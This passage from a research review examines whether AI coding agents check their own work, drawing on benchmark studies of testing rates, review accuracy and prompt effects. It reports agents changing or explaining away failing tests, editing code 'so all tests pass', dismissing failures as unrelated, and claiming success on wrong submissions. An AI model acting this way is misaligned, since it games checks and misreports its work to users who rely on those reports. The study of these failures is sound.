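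Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in how often a model wrote test files for the issues it solved and the ones it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file for 84.9% of the issues it solved and 79.7% of the others. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the figures were 97.5% and 97.8%. The largest gap was about ten points, for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner. Differences between models were much larger, with a gap of 96 points between the models that wrote test files most and least often.

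Both results can be true because they compare different things. Mehtiyev and Assunção's correlation is across agents, which differ in much more than how often they check. In one of their examples, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 attempted a one-line Django fix in the same scaffold, taking 37 and 36 steps. Claude made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Running the tests would hardly have helped code with that many syntax errors. The sample ranges from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, so the whole correlation could come from newer models writing better code and also testing more.

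For example, suppose agent A tests 90% of its tasks and solves 70%, agent B tests 30% and solves 30%, and testing makes no difference to either agent's success rate. If each agent gets 100 tasks and we pool the results, the tested work succeeds 60% of the time (72 of 120 tasks) and the untested work 35% (28 of 80), only because A did most of the tested work.

Checking may still help even though testing rates differ little between the issues a model solves and those it doesn't. Kimi wrote test files for 488 of 500 issues, leaving only 12 for comparison. A model that always tests will have the same testing rate on solved and unsolved tasks, even if the tests turn a third of its tasks from failures into successes. Difficulty can also hide a benefit, because agents tend to keep testing when they are struggling. Across the six models, agents ran their new test files 6.5 times per unsolved issue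 and 4.8 times per solved one.

DeepSeek solved 63% of the issues for which it wrote a test file and 40% of the rest (23 of 58). A benefit from testing would explain the gap, but so would runs that broke down before the agent wrote a test.

Comparisons of successful and failed runs can reverse depending on how the runs are grouped, as Mehtiyev and Assunção found for run length. All 19 agents took more steps on the tasks they failed than on those they solved. But on 63% of the tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took more steps on average. Hard tasks make every agent's runs longer, and better agents also tend to work longer on a given task. The share of validation steps could hide similar opposing effects.

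One exception to their correlation is the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which solved 78.5% of tasks in a scaffold called Trae while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that the model gets its repairs right without needing to test them. That may be right, but they identified checks by matching text patterns in the logs, and the share is so low that the patterns may have missed some of the model's checks. Two other habits predicted success better than validation did. Agents that read more code before their first edit did better (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing did worse (−0.78).

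Mehtiyev and Assunção compared six agents and found that the share of steps each spent on validation varied little with the size of the correct repair. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation for small and large repairs alike, and weak agents spent 12–19%. The scaffold also made little difference to the amount of validation. Claude 4 Sonnet took 18.2 validation steps per run in one scaffold and 20.0 in another, although the second scaffold's instructions were 16 times as long. This bears on the question of incentives because an agent that weighed the chance of an error against the effort of checking would presumably spend a larger share of its steps on validation when the repair was bigger, so a flat share looks more like a habit.

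The evidence that checking is a habit has two weaknesses. First, harder tasks produced longer runs, so an agent that always spends 35% of its steps on validation still runs more checks on a hard task than on an easy one. Second, an agent can't know the size of the correct repair in advance, and that size is a poor guide to difficulty, since 12 of the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved needed a change of at most ten lines in a single file.

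## Do the checks agents write catch their mistakes?

Frequent checks help little if they can't find an agent's errors. Coding agents ran tests before almost all of more than 55,000 submissions, but the submissions that followed a passing run were wrong nearly as often as the rest.

### What a passing test is worth

Take the agent from the earlier example, which gets 30% of its jobs wrong (e = 0.3), and assume that correct code always passes its tests. Wrong code passes only when the test misses the error, which happens with probability 1 − d. After a pass, the chance that the work is still wrong is:

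e × (1 − d) / (e × (1 − d) + (1 − e))

If the test catches 90% of errors, the chance that work is wrong despite passing is 0.03 / 0.73, or 4%. If it catches half of them, the chance is 18%. If it catches one in twenty, the chance is 29%, compared with 30% before the test, so the agent learns almost nothing from the pass, even though the test prints the same message as in the other two cases.

A high detection rate isn't enough if the test also rejects correct programs. With a false-alarm rate of f, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − e) × (1 − f). A test that rejects half of the wrong programs and half of the correct ones leaves the chance that a passing program is wrong at 30%.

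Studies of submitted work can underrate an agent's tests because they miss bugs that the tests exposed and the agent fixed before submitting. The studies below measure how well the final checks catch the errors that remain.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request is for a change the project's developers once made. Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, which the agent never sees. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and starts from the code it left after the previous one. The hidden tests run after every submission, but the agent never learns the results, and it receives the next request even if its last submission failed.

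Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of the attempts ended with a project that passed all the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last at 39%. Only 39% of all attempts got through the 20 requests without missing one or breaking something that had worked.

The paper gives two very different success rates for single requests because it measures them from different starting points. According to its abstract, agents complete 95% of requests "taken one at a time". The closest match in the detailed results is the success rate on code known to be correct, which was 93–97% when that code was the developers' own. In the chains, agents completed only 66–84% of requests. But a request in a chain also counts as failed if a test from an earlier request is still failing, so one early mistake can make many later requests count as failed.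 Only 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure.

An agent that fails 4.6% of its requests has only a 39% chance of getting through 20 without a failure (0.954^20). An undetected mistake also makes the next request harder. The researchers gave three models the same follow-up requests on two versions of the code. The models failed 6–14% of the requests on the developers' correct code and 22–29% on code that contained their own undetected mistake, though for one of the three, Claude Fable 5, the difference could be due to chance. When the agents' earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it was almost as good a base for follow-up requests as the developers' code.

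The agents ran a test program before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run were wrong almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). A passing run preceded 59% of the wrong submissions and, by these figures, about 61% of the correct ones.

The researchers also drew a sample of 600 submissions from earlier runs of five models, half of them silent misses and half correct. The agents had run tests in 99.7% of the misses and 98.7% of the correct submissions. The last test run had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the correct submissions, so a passing last run did not go with fewer misses. (The difference between 78% and 73% is small enough to be chance.)

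The agent finished on a passing run and then claimed success in 61.3% of the misses and 49.7% of the correct submissions. If 8.6% of submissions are wrong, as in the larger count, about one in ten of these claims is false. The share is higher in this sample because it contains far more misses than ordinary work does. Users therefore can't dismiss the claims, but the claims hardly help them tell wrong submissions from correct ones.

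### What the agents were running

Much of this testing could not have caught the new errors. In half of the misses where the agent claimed success after a passing run, that run was the project's existing test suite. Developers wrote those tests before the new feature existed, so the tests can show that an agent has broken something old but provide little evidence that the feature works. Agents wrote test files, including temporary ones, in only 21.7% of the misses and 10% of the correct submissions. The prompt's instruction not to modify tests may have discouraged them from adding any. The 600 submissions are therefore good evidence about which checks agents choose to run, but weaker evidence about which tests they can write.

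Existing tests can also lead an agent to add mistakes. In one request, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for writing out lists. Two old tests of a different function failed because they expected a colon that had been deliberately left out in an earlier request. Fable 5 established that both tests were failing before it started. It still added the colon "so all tests pass" and reported 87 passes, but the change broke two hidden tests. The s in the earlier cost-benefit rule is the chance of this kind of damage.

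In another case, GPT-5.6 had to let three Python decorators work together on one function. (A decorator is a label above a function that changes what happens to it.) While handling the previous request, it had made each of them work alone. GPT-5.6 checked for existing behaviour it should preserve, but concluded that there was none because the decorators were new. It then removed the ability to use two of them alone. It tested the combined form, which worked, and all 41 relevant visible tests passed. The researchers chose this case for its clarity, so it isn't necessarily typical, but 44% of the first failures in a chain involved breaking something that used to work.

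Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. A model reran 1,733 doubtful failures and judged that in 795 of them the hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A careful test written from the specification could have missed these 795, which make up about a sixth of all 4,787 failures. Still, another model or another attempt passed nearly all of those requests.

### Errors that agents walk past

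In BOBA-Bench, an agent may miss an old error because it no longer remembers the old request. *FeatureArc* avoids this problem by having agents build each feature over 2 to 10 stages in a single continuing session, so the earlier specifications are part of the conversation. Ten agents attempted 73 such features. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

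When a stage had failed, the agent went through the next stage without noticing the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. It noticed the error in only 50 stages, and in 34 of those it repaired it. The agents could evidently fix many of their errors once they had found them. (Language models read the session logs to decide whether an agent had noticed, and a human reviewer agreed with them in 56 of 60 sampled stages.)

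The agents' final self-tests were nearly useless for telling correct stages from incorrect ones. About 74% of stages ended with a passing self-test, and 52.7% of those passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures give rough values for d and f, with the final self-test failing in about 15% of incorrect stages and about 13% of correct ones. Earlier tests may still have helped the agents.

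Agents' own passing tests were least reliable when the agent was building on a mistake. Of the 713 stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5% were correct. The new tests mostly covered the new code and rarely checked the earlier stages. The agents also worked much the same way whether or not the previous stage had failed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, spent 15% of its tool calls on testing in both cases.

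Checking more of the specification helped somewhat. When an agent's checks tested every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they tested only some. The gap was about as large in a comparison limited to the same stages of the same features (50.4% and 38.5%). Yet in 239 stages, the agent started from working code, checked every criterion, saw its tests pass and still submitted wrong work.

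### Six kinds of failed verification

Hamdi and colleagues identified six kinds of verification failure from 249 failed submissions to physics simulation tasks. In these tasks, a program divides an object into small elements and computes how it bends, stretches or vibrates. They do not say whether each kind of failure comes from a lack of skill or from skipping a step, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

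| What went wrong | Share of failed submissions | Skill or omission? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | Could be either |
| The tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | Mostly skill |
| The code and the expected result shared an error | 28.5% | Skill |
| The agent changed or explained away a failing test | 12.0% | Could be either |
| The agent edited the code after testing and did not test again | 6.0% | Omission |
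| The assertion was too loose to catch the error | 4.4% | Mostly skill |

The categories overlap, and more than half of the submissions had both of the first two faults.

A general property must be true of any correct answer, but it is also true of many wrong ones. For the shop's shipping rule, an agent might check that the fee is always between €0 and €5, which is true even of the buggy function. In one of the simulation tasks, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that its program handled rigid movements properly. It took this as proof that the method was right, but the program then failed on a distorted shape. Agents may rely on such checks because they are convenient, but the more basic problem is that agents have no independent answer to compare with. A person would have the same trouble, since working out by hand how a distorted block vibrates is much harder than checking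 for symmetry.

Missing cases are harder to classify. An agent that tests only a perfect cube may not know that such programs tend to go wrong on distorted shapes, or it may know and still stop at the first test that passes. The session log looks the same either way. Since missing cases are the most common of the six faults, the table can't settle whether agents lack the skill to write good checks.

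Failing to test again after an edit is the one clear omission, since rerunning an existing test requires no extra understanding of physics. A simple rule in the scaffold could prevent this fault, but it accounts for only 6% of the failures. Omissions may also be rarer here than in everyday use, because the prompt for one of the two scaffolds told the agents to write and run tests.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. Three language models classified each submission and agreed completely on only 104 of the 249. A fourth model decided the rest.

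### When the code and the test share a mistake

An agent that misreads a request can make the same mistake in its code and its tests, as in the shipping example. The tests then pass even though the code is wrong, so d is zero for this kind of error.

Shared errors therefore limit what more testing can achieve. Suppose a third of an agent's errors are misreadings that its tests repeat, and the tests catch 90% of its other errors. The overall detection rate is then 60%, and with e = 0.3, about 15% of the work that passes is still wrong. If the agent improves its tests until they catch every other error, that figure falls only to 12.5%, because the misreadings (10% of all jobs) still pass. Getting below that requires a test based on something other than the agent's own reading, such as a worked example from the user, a published result or the output of an older program that people trust.

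The 28.5% from the simulation tasks is a share of the errors that remained after the agents' tests had removed some others, so it can't simply replace "a third" in this calculation. Shared errors are probably less common among all the errors an agent makes. But as an agent gets better at catching ordinary bugs, shared errors will make up a growing part of what remains.

*FeatureArc* offers some support for this. In 239 stages, the agent's work was wrong even though it had checked every criterion and seen its tests pass. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. In a sample of 60 such stages, a specification explicitly stated the missed behaviour in 34. The behaviour could be inferred from the specifications in another 12 and from the existing code in the remaining 14.

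Having a second agent check the work doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because different models make some of the same mistakes. When two models both failed somewhere in the same BOBA-Bench chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if failures were unrelated. Four of the other nine models also failed the two hidden tests that GPT-5.6 failed when it broke the decorators. Part of this overlap comes from difficult requests or hidden tests that require too much, rather than from a shared misreading. Even so, users can't count on a second model for a fully independent opinion.

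### When finding errors is the whole job

If agents write poor tests only because testing is a side task, they should do much better when it is the main task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes close to testing this with a review experiment. It paired each of 1,090 wrong implementations by the ten models with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could run the code, write tests and use up to 60 model calls before accepting or rejecting the program.

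The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted almost everything, and others rejected good and bad code alike. The last column below applies the passing-test formula to the review, again with e = 0.3.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Chance that accepted code is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 29% |
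| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 29% |

Before any review, the chance is 30%. GPT-6 Astra catches far more wrong code than Claude Fable 5, but it also rejects more than half of the correct code, so its approval is no stronger evidence that code is correct than Claude Fable 5's.

Nearly all the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. But the tests failed on the wrong program and passed on the correct one in only 2–13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. This is stronger evidence of a lack of skill than anything in the ordinary sessions, because the agent had no code of its own to finish and was assigned to find errors.

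The comparison was hard, however, because the wrong programs had been submitted as finished, usually after testing, so most of the easy bugs were already gone. Some programs broke behaviour that was required by an earlier request but might not appear in the current specification. A reviewer might do considerably better on a random sample of faulty code.

The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong programs. This would happen if a model misread a request the same way when writing a program and when checking it. But the models also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they may simply be more likely to accept code that looks like theirs.

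In a smaller experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone. Only 30–56% of the test suites accepted the developers' correct implementation. The rest rejected it, probably because the models had misunderstood the request, guessed at details or written tests that don't work. The share of suites that rejected wrong implementations ranged from 13% for Claude Fable 5 to 84% for GLM-5.2, but these figures are rough because the models had produced few wrong programs to try the tests on.

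Models do far better when someone else has decided what to test. In the test-writing part of the simulation study, GPT-6 Astra got 82.6% of its tests right, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna got 74.3%. The prompt gave them each test's name and purpose, so they still had to work out the expected result but didn't have to think of the distorted shape themselves. The tasks and faults differ from those in BOBA-Bench, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents are better at writing a test that has been described to them than at deciding which test is needed.

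### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues also split the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the specification, without access to the source code, and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 were.

One session shows how a separate tester can help. Fable 5.1 had written a program to compute how a rubber-like material deforms, and its results matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and other ways of dividing the material, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After a first correction, 4 still failed. Astra then found that shifting the whole boundary sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount. Fable 5.1 traced the error to an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed all of Astra's tests and the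 hidden evaluation.

Fable 5.1 was evidently able to fix the program, and a tester that started from the specification could find faults that Fable's own check had missed. It is less clear how much splitting the work between two agents helps in general. The study compared the pairs with the same two models writing code in one go, without running anything. It did not test either model as a single agent that can run and revise its code, so some of the improvement may not be due to the second agent. The better pair used Fable 5.1 as the tester, although Astra had scored much higher at writing tests. A model's score for writing tests on request may be a poor guide to how well it finds faults in a real program.

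### Could the weak tests just be a lack of effort?

A model that could write a better test may still write a weak one if it has little reason to do more. Several of the findings above fit this explanation. In *FeatureArc*, agents dismissed 321 of 367 failures in their final self-tests as unrelated or as older than their own changes. They checked only 23 of those 321 by running the same test on the starting code, which takes one command. In about 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour, those tests didn't compile, often because the agent had left out a name that they needed. For 44% of the missing names, the agent could have found the name in the specification it had just received, which takes no special testing skill.

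Similarly, in at least 43 of the 300 misses in the sample of 600 submissions, the agent's own check caught a mistake but the agent submitted anyway. In each case, the agent's test output included a test that the submission later failed in the hidden evaluation, and the agent's last mention of that test still described it as failing.

A better way to judge the objection is to give agents a strong reason to look for an error and see how many they find. BOBA-Bench did this with the outside message described earlier, which reported a failure and allowed one repair but gave no hint about where the error was.

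Using the message throughout the chains raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 percentage points and GPT-5.6 only one, and for three of the ten models the gain could be due to chance. The repairs also did some damage, since the share of chains in which something broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 points.

Most of the errors remained, however. In a version of the experiment that continued the original conversation, five models repaired 29–45% of their misses after one message saying the work was wrong. If low effort had been the main problem, that message should have led the models to find most of the errors. When the message also named the failing tests, the repair rate rose from 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6 and by about as much for Kimi K3. So the models had trouble finding the errors, and also had trouble fixing them even with a strong clue.

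Two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, got the same message again each time a repair failed, for up to eight rounds. Between the first round and the eighth, the share of misses repaired rose from 30% to 54% for GPT-5.6 and from 31% to 59% for Kimi K3. Further attempts therefore fixed many errors that the first had not, as the low-effort explanation predicts. But the agent also learned from each new message that its latest guess was wrong, which an agent working alone would not know. The gains became small after the fourth round, and more than 40% of the misses remained at the end. GPT-5.6 typically made 78 model calls on a miss that it never repaired, so it had not given up early.

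The same weakness appears when agents are wrongly told that their work failed. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra this about correct work, the models resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time. Otherwise they changed something, and in about 98% of cases the result still passed. The models may only have been obeying, since the message ordered them to fix the code. Still, an agent with a reliable test of its own would have had reason to resubmit the code unchanged.

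Low effort thus explains some of the weak checking, especially the unread specifications and the failures that agents dismissed. It is a poor explanation for errors that survive a direct warning, eight attempts and dozens of model calls. However, none of these experiments measured the best tests the models could write. Nobody tuned the prompts for test writing, trained the reviewers to review or rewarded them for correct verdicts. The low detection rates show what current agents do when asked to look for errors, and the same models might find more with better preparation.

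## Do cost, stakes and task wording change whether agents check?

If an agent decides whether a check is worthwhile instead of testing out of habit, changing a task's cost, stakes or wording should change how often it checks. Experiments can measure this even when the quality of the agent's tests is unknown.

### A price on every test

Ding and colleagues built three tasks in which a model can run checks to gather information before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each check shrinks the reward by a set factor. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all three.

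The simplest task, Pandora's Box, hides a prize in one of three boxes. In one game, the prize has a 4% chance of being in box A, 68% in B and 28% in C, and each look inside a box cuts the reward to a fifth of its value. The model should guess B without looking, which earns 0.68 points on average. Looking inside B first, then guessing C if B is empty, earns only 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.19, where 0.875 is the chance that the prize is in C if it isn't in B.

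Over 100 games, the model scored 0.476 points on average when the prompt left out the probabilities and 0.625 when it stated them. The best policy scores 0.649. Stating the probabilities also raised the rate of optimal play in these games from 23% to 94%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, though, the model played only 20% of games optimally even when the prompt stated the probabilities.

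In the second task, the model answers a factual question and can first look up a document. Looking it up gives a higher expected reward if the model's accuracy with the document, times the discount, exceeds its accuracy without it. The model therefore needs to know how likely it is to be right. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 3 points, but giving the model the corrected figure raised its reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

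The third task involves code. The model has to answer a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score, without knowing how the file is formatted. It doesn't know whether commas, semicolons or tabs separate the values, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first line. The file name offers hints. For example, "eu" in the name makes semicolons more likely. At each turn, the model can do one of three things:

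- Run unit tests, each of which reveals one formatting detail with certainty.
- Write a program based on its best guess, run it and see the output.
- Give a final answer, which ends the task.

Suppose a program depends on three details, and each test of a detail and each program run multiplies the reward by 0.8. The most likely option for each detail is right about 67% of the time, so guesses at all three are right 30% of the time. Testing all three details and then running the program earns 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Running the program on guesses, and testing the details only if it fails, earns 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.8⁵ = 0.47 on average, so the model should guess first. If a program run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first earns 0.21 and guessing first earns 0.18, so the model should test first.

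Ding and colleagues set the penalty for running a program at half, one, two and four times the penalty for a test. The prompted model never ran the program first at any of these settings. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included the penalties cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the model still always began with a test. In one session, the trained model inferred from a ".tsv" filename that the file was probably tab-separated, and tested for tabs anyway "to be safe".

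The model became more flexible when the prompt stated how likely each format was, using estimates from a small predictor trained on file names. It tried the program first in some tasks, and did so less often when the penalty for running the program was high. With these estimates, the reward was 0.240 without reinforcement learning and 0.268 with it. The improvement over reinforcement learning without estimates was statistically significant only when the penalty for a program run was no larger than that for a test. The study does not report the reward for the best possible policy in this task, so 0.268 is only a lower limit on what the other agents could have earned. When the estimates confidently favoured the wrong formats, the reward fell to 0.203, below that of the trained model with no estimates.

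These agents tested too much, whereas the usual complaint is that agents test too little. The experiment also supplied perfect tests and listed them in the prompt, so the agents needed no skill at writing tests. Knowing how likely an error is may still matter in ordinary coding. An agent warned about high stakes learns how bad an error would be, but must still estimate its likelihood.

### Coding agents on a test budget

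Real coding agents also respond to being told that test runs have a cost, though some barely do. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same 200 bug-fixing tasks under five conditions. One prompt said "You CAN run tests and scripts, but each execution has a cost". Two others set a budget of one or three test runs, but nothing enforced it. Another told the agents not to run tests, and the software the project needed was missing. The table shows how many test runs the agents attempted per task, averaged over the two halves of the task set.

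| Condition | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | Codex (GPT-5.2) | OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.1 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| "Each execution has a cost" | 7.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| Budget of three | 7.9 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| Budget of one | 6.3 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Tests forbidden | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Mentioning a cost, without giving a figure, cut testing by about 18% in Claude Code and 32% in Codex, but hardly changed it in OpenCode. When prompts set a budget for runs, Codex roughly kept to it, while Claude Code attempted six runs on a budget of one. These prompts included the line "Unused budget is wasted opportunity!", which encourages agents to use up their runs. The results are therefore a poor measure of how agents respond to scarcity alone.

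Testing is therefore not a fixed habit in Claude Code and Codex. But both agents may have taken the mention of cost as a hint to test less, without working out which tests were worth running. The averages can't show whether the agents dropped the least useful tests.

### Higher stakes, outside coding

No coding experiment described here raises the stakes while keeping the task the same. The closest parallel is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which asked four models to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection. The model could launch at once or inspect a safety report first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and calling off the launch earned nothing. Inspecting the report deducted between 0 and 60 points.

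The models inspected much more often when the possible problem was more serious. OpenAI's o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 51% to 98%. The points at stake were the same at every level, so either the models were responding to the described harm as well as the score, or they treated a more serious problem as more likely to make the launch fail.

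The probability of a problem had a much smaller effect, although it strongly affects the score. If every hidden problem causes a failure, and the model calls off the launch when it finds one, inspection gains an average of 150 × p points, where p is the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at p = 10%, too few to justify an inspection that costs 30 or 60 points, and 105 points at p = 70%, enough to justify either. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points in three of the models. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, inspected almost every time anyway. Nearly all the models' explanations used the language of expected value, so a model can describe its choice as a calculation without weighing the numbers properly.

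To study the effect of point deductions separately, Tafveez changed only the text about inspection in 50 scenarios. All four models inspected every time when inspecting deducted no points. When it deducted 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Models had already inspected less often in some of these scenarios, so the rates probably exaggerate the typical effect. Skipping inspection also often gave the better expected score, since inspecting with a 60-point deduction raises that score only if a problem is more than 40% likely.

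Adding an obligation to fix any problem found by inspection partly reversed the fall in two models. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% to between 47% and 55%, depending on whether the text also threatened to cancel the project, and Opus 4.8's rose from 72% to between 92% and 96%. The other two models' rates hardly changed. If the models were avoiding responsibility, the obligation should have made them inspect less. Tafveez suggests that it may have made inspection look like part of the procedure, but the experiment didn't test this. When inspection was free, the threat of cancellation did cut o3's rate from 100% to 40%, but the rate recovered to 86% when only the duty to fix problems remained. The possible loss of points evidently reduced o3's inspection rate more than the duty did.

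This result is relevant to coding agents because models that could inspect in every case often chose not to when inspecting had a price. They didn't have to write a test, since opening the report revealed the problem. The percentages don't carry over to coding agents. The models made one choice from a short menu that listed the price and probability, whereas a coding agent has to notice that something needs checking and decide how to check it. An agent's test also takes time and tokens, which may not reduce its score.

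### When the bug is already fixed

Task wording can also change what an agent thinks it has to do to succeed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studied this with FixedBench, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the reported bug has already been fixed. In the shop example, a customer complains about paying for shipping on a €50 order, but a colleague has since corrected the rule. The agent should try a €50 order, see that the fee is now zero and leave the code alone. FixedBench doesn't penalize edits to tests, comments or documentation.

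Five models, each in a standard scaffold, made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of tasks, even though the tests were ready to run and the latest commit was the fix.

Gloaguen and colleagues then changed the prompt and the environment for two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code unchanged.

| Prompt and setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
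| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Asked to edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Asked to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Asked to reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Bug report only, with a correct test supplied | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Bug report only, without version history or a working setup | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Asked to reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone, without version history or a working setup | 72.9% | 85.0% |

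Asking agents only to reproduce the issue didn't help Sonnet, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The big improvement came when the prompt also said, "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes."

The session logs help explain why, though a language model classified them and its labels matched human ones only moderately well. With the bug report alone, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of tasks. Asking for a reproduction raised this to 70.0%, and Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of tasks, up from 68.0%. But it left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 28 of the 200 tasks it edited code it had recognised as already fixed. It may have done so because the prompt told it to "fix the issue". When the prompt allowed it to change nothing, Sonnet recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in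 80.5% of tasks.

This is good evidence of a problem with propensity. The successful prompt gave Sonnet no test, tool or extra knowledge of the code, yet it tried to reproduce the bug almost twice as often as with the bug report alone, so it was already able to try. The results with the reproduction prompt also show that checking is only part of the problem, because an agent that believes it must deliver a change gets little use from a check showing that it shouldn't.

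Removing the version history and the working setup made checking harder, and both models left the code alone less often. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. When given only the bug report, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug first in far fewer of the sessions where it correctly left the code alone. When the prompt also allowed it to leave the code unchanged, that rate stayed at about 82%. A clear instruction thus kept the model checking even when checking took more work.

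Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased how often it correctly made no edits only from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Supplying a correct test helped more, but both models still made unnecessary edits in more than a quarter of tasks. A test can't help if the agent doesn't run it, or if the agent treats the task as requiring a change even after the test passes.

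The prompt that worked best also hinted at the answer by raising the possibility that the bug was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues tested what happens when that hint is wrong. In 150 tasks, they gave the agents the original bug report and code that still contained a weaker model's failed fix, so the agents should have repaired it. With the bug report alone, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the improved prompt, these shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

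Both models therefore left broken code alone at least as often as correct code. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks, and the faulty fixes came from harder problems. Still, the prompt raised inaction in both cases, which looks more like a greater willingness to leave code alone than a better ability to tell whether it works.

A low propensity to check is a poor explanation for these remaining failures. The prompt told the agents to check and allowed for either outcome, and the same wording led Sonnet to check first more than 80% of the time on the already fixed tasks. If it did so here too, many of its checks must have missed the fault. A faulty fix can make the example in the bug report work while breaking something else, so that an order of €50 ships free but one of €80 no longer does. An agent that tries only €50 will conclude that the bug is gone. Sonnet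 solved 27.3% of these problems when it started from the original code but 8.7% with the faulty fix in place, and the improved prompt didn't raise the lower figure.

The improved prompt also made no clear difference to ordinary bug fixing. On the unfixed versions of the FixedBench tasks, Sonnet solved 72.0% with the bug report alone and 72.5% with the improved prompt. GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% and 65.5%, respectively. Both changes are within the margin of error.

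### Checks that cost more than they return

Coding agents can also rerun a test when neither the code nor the test has changed, which will usually give the same result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for such repeats in 1,200 sessions from Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Depending on the model and scaffold, agents repeated a test without changing their fix in 50% to 83% of tasks, but the repeats made up no more than 5.4% of the average cost of a task.

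Many of the repeated test runs happened for reasons other than excessive care. Some agents didn't know how to start the project's tests and kept getting the same error, as Claude Code did in one Django task when it ran the same test module eight times. Others had cut off the output and needed to see it again. Others were stuck on a diagnosis and reran the test without trying anything new. Only this last group clearly had the information they needed.

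Hu and colleagues gave agents a short set of working principles, including one to rerun tests only when the code had changed or new evidence justified it. Repeated test runs fell in six of eight comparisons, by up to 39%, but rose in the other two, both on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The principles also covered rereading files and rewriting scripts, so the overall savings of up to 42% can't be attributed to less testing.

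The cost is much larger if it includes everything an agent does after its tests first pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after that point, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and tidy up. In sessions where a test had passed, these commands accounted for 42% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent, a scaffold with more tools. In 80–87% of these mini-SWE-agent sessions, the final fix was the same as when the test first passed.

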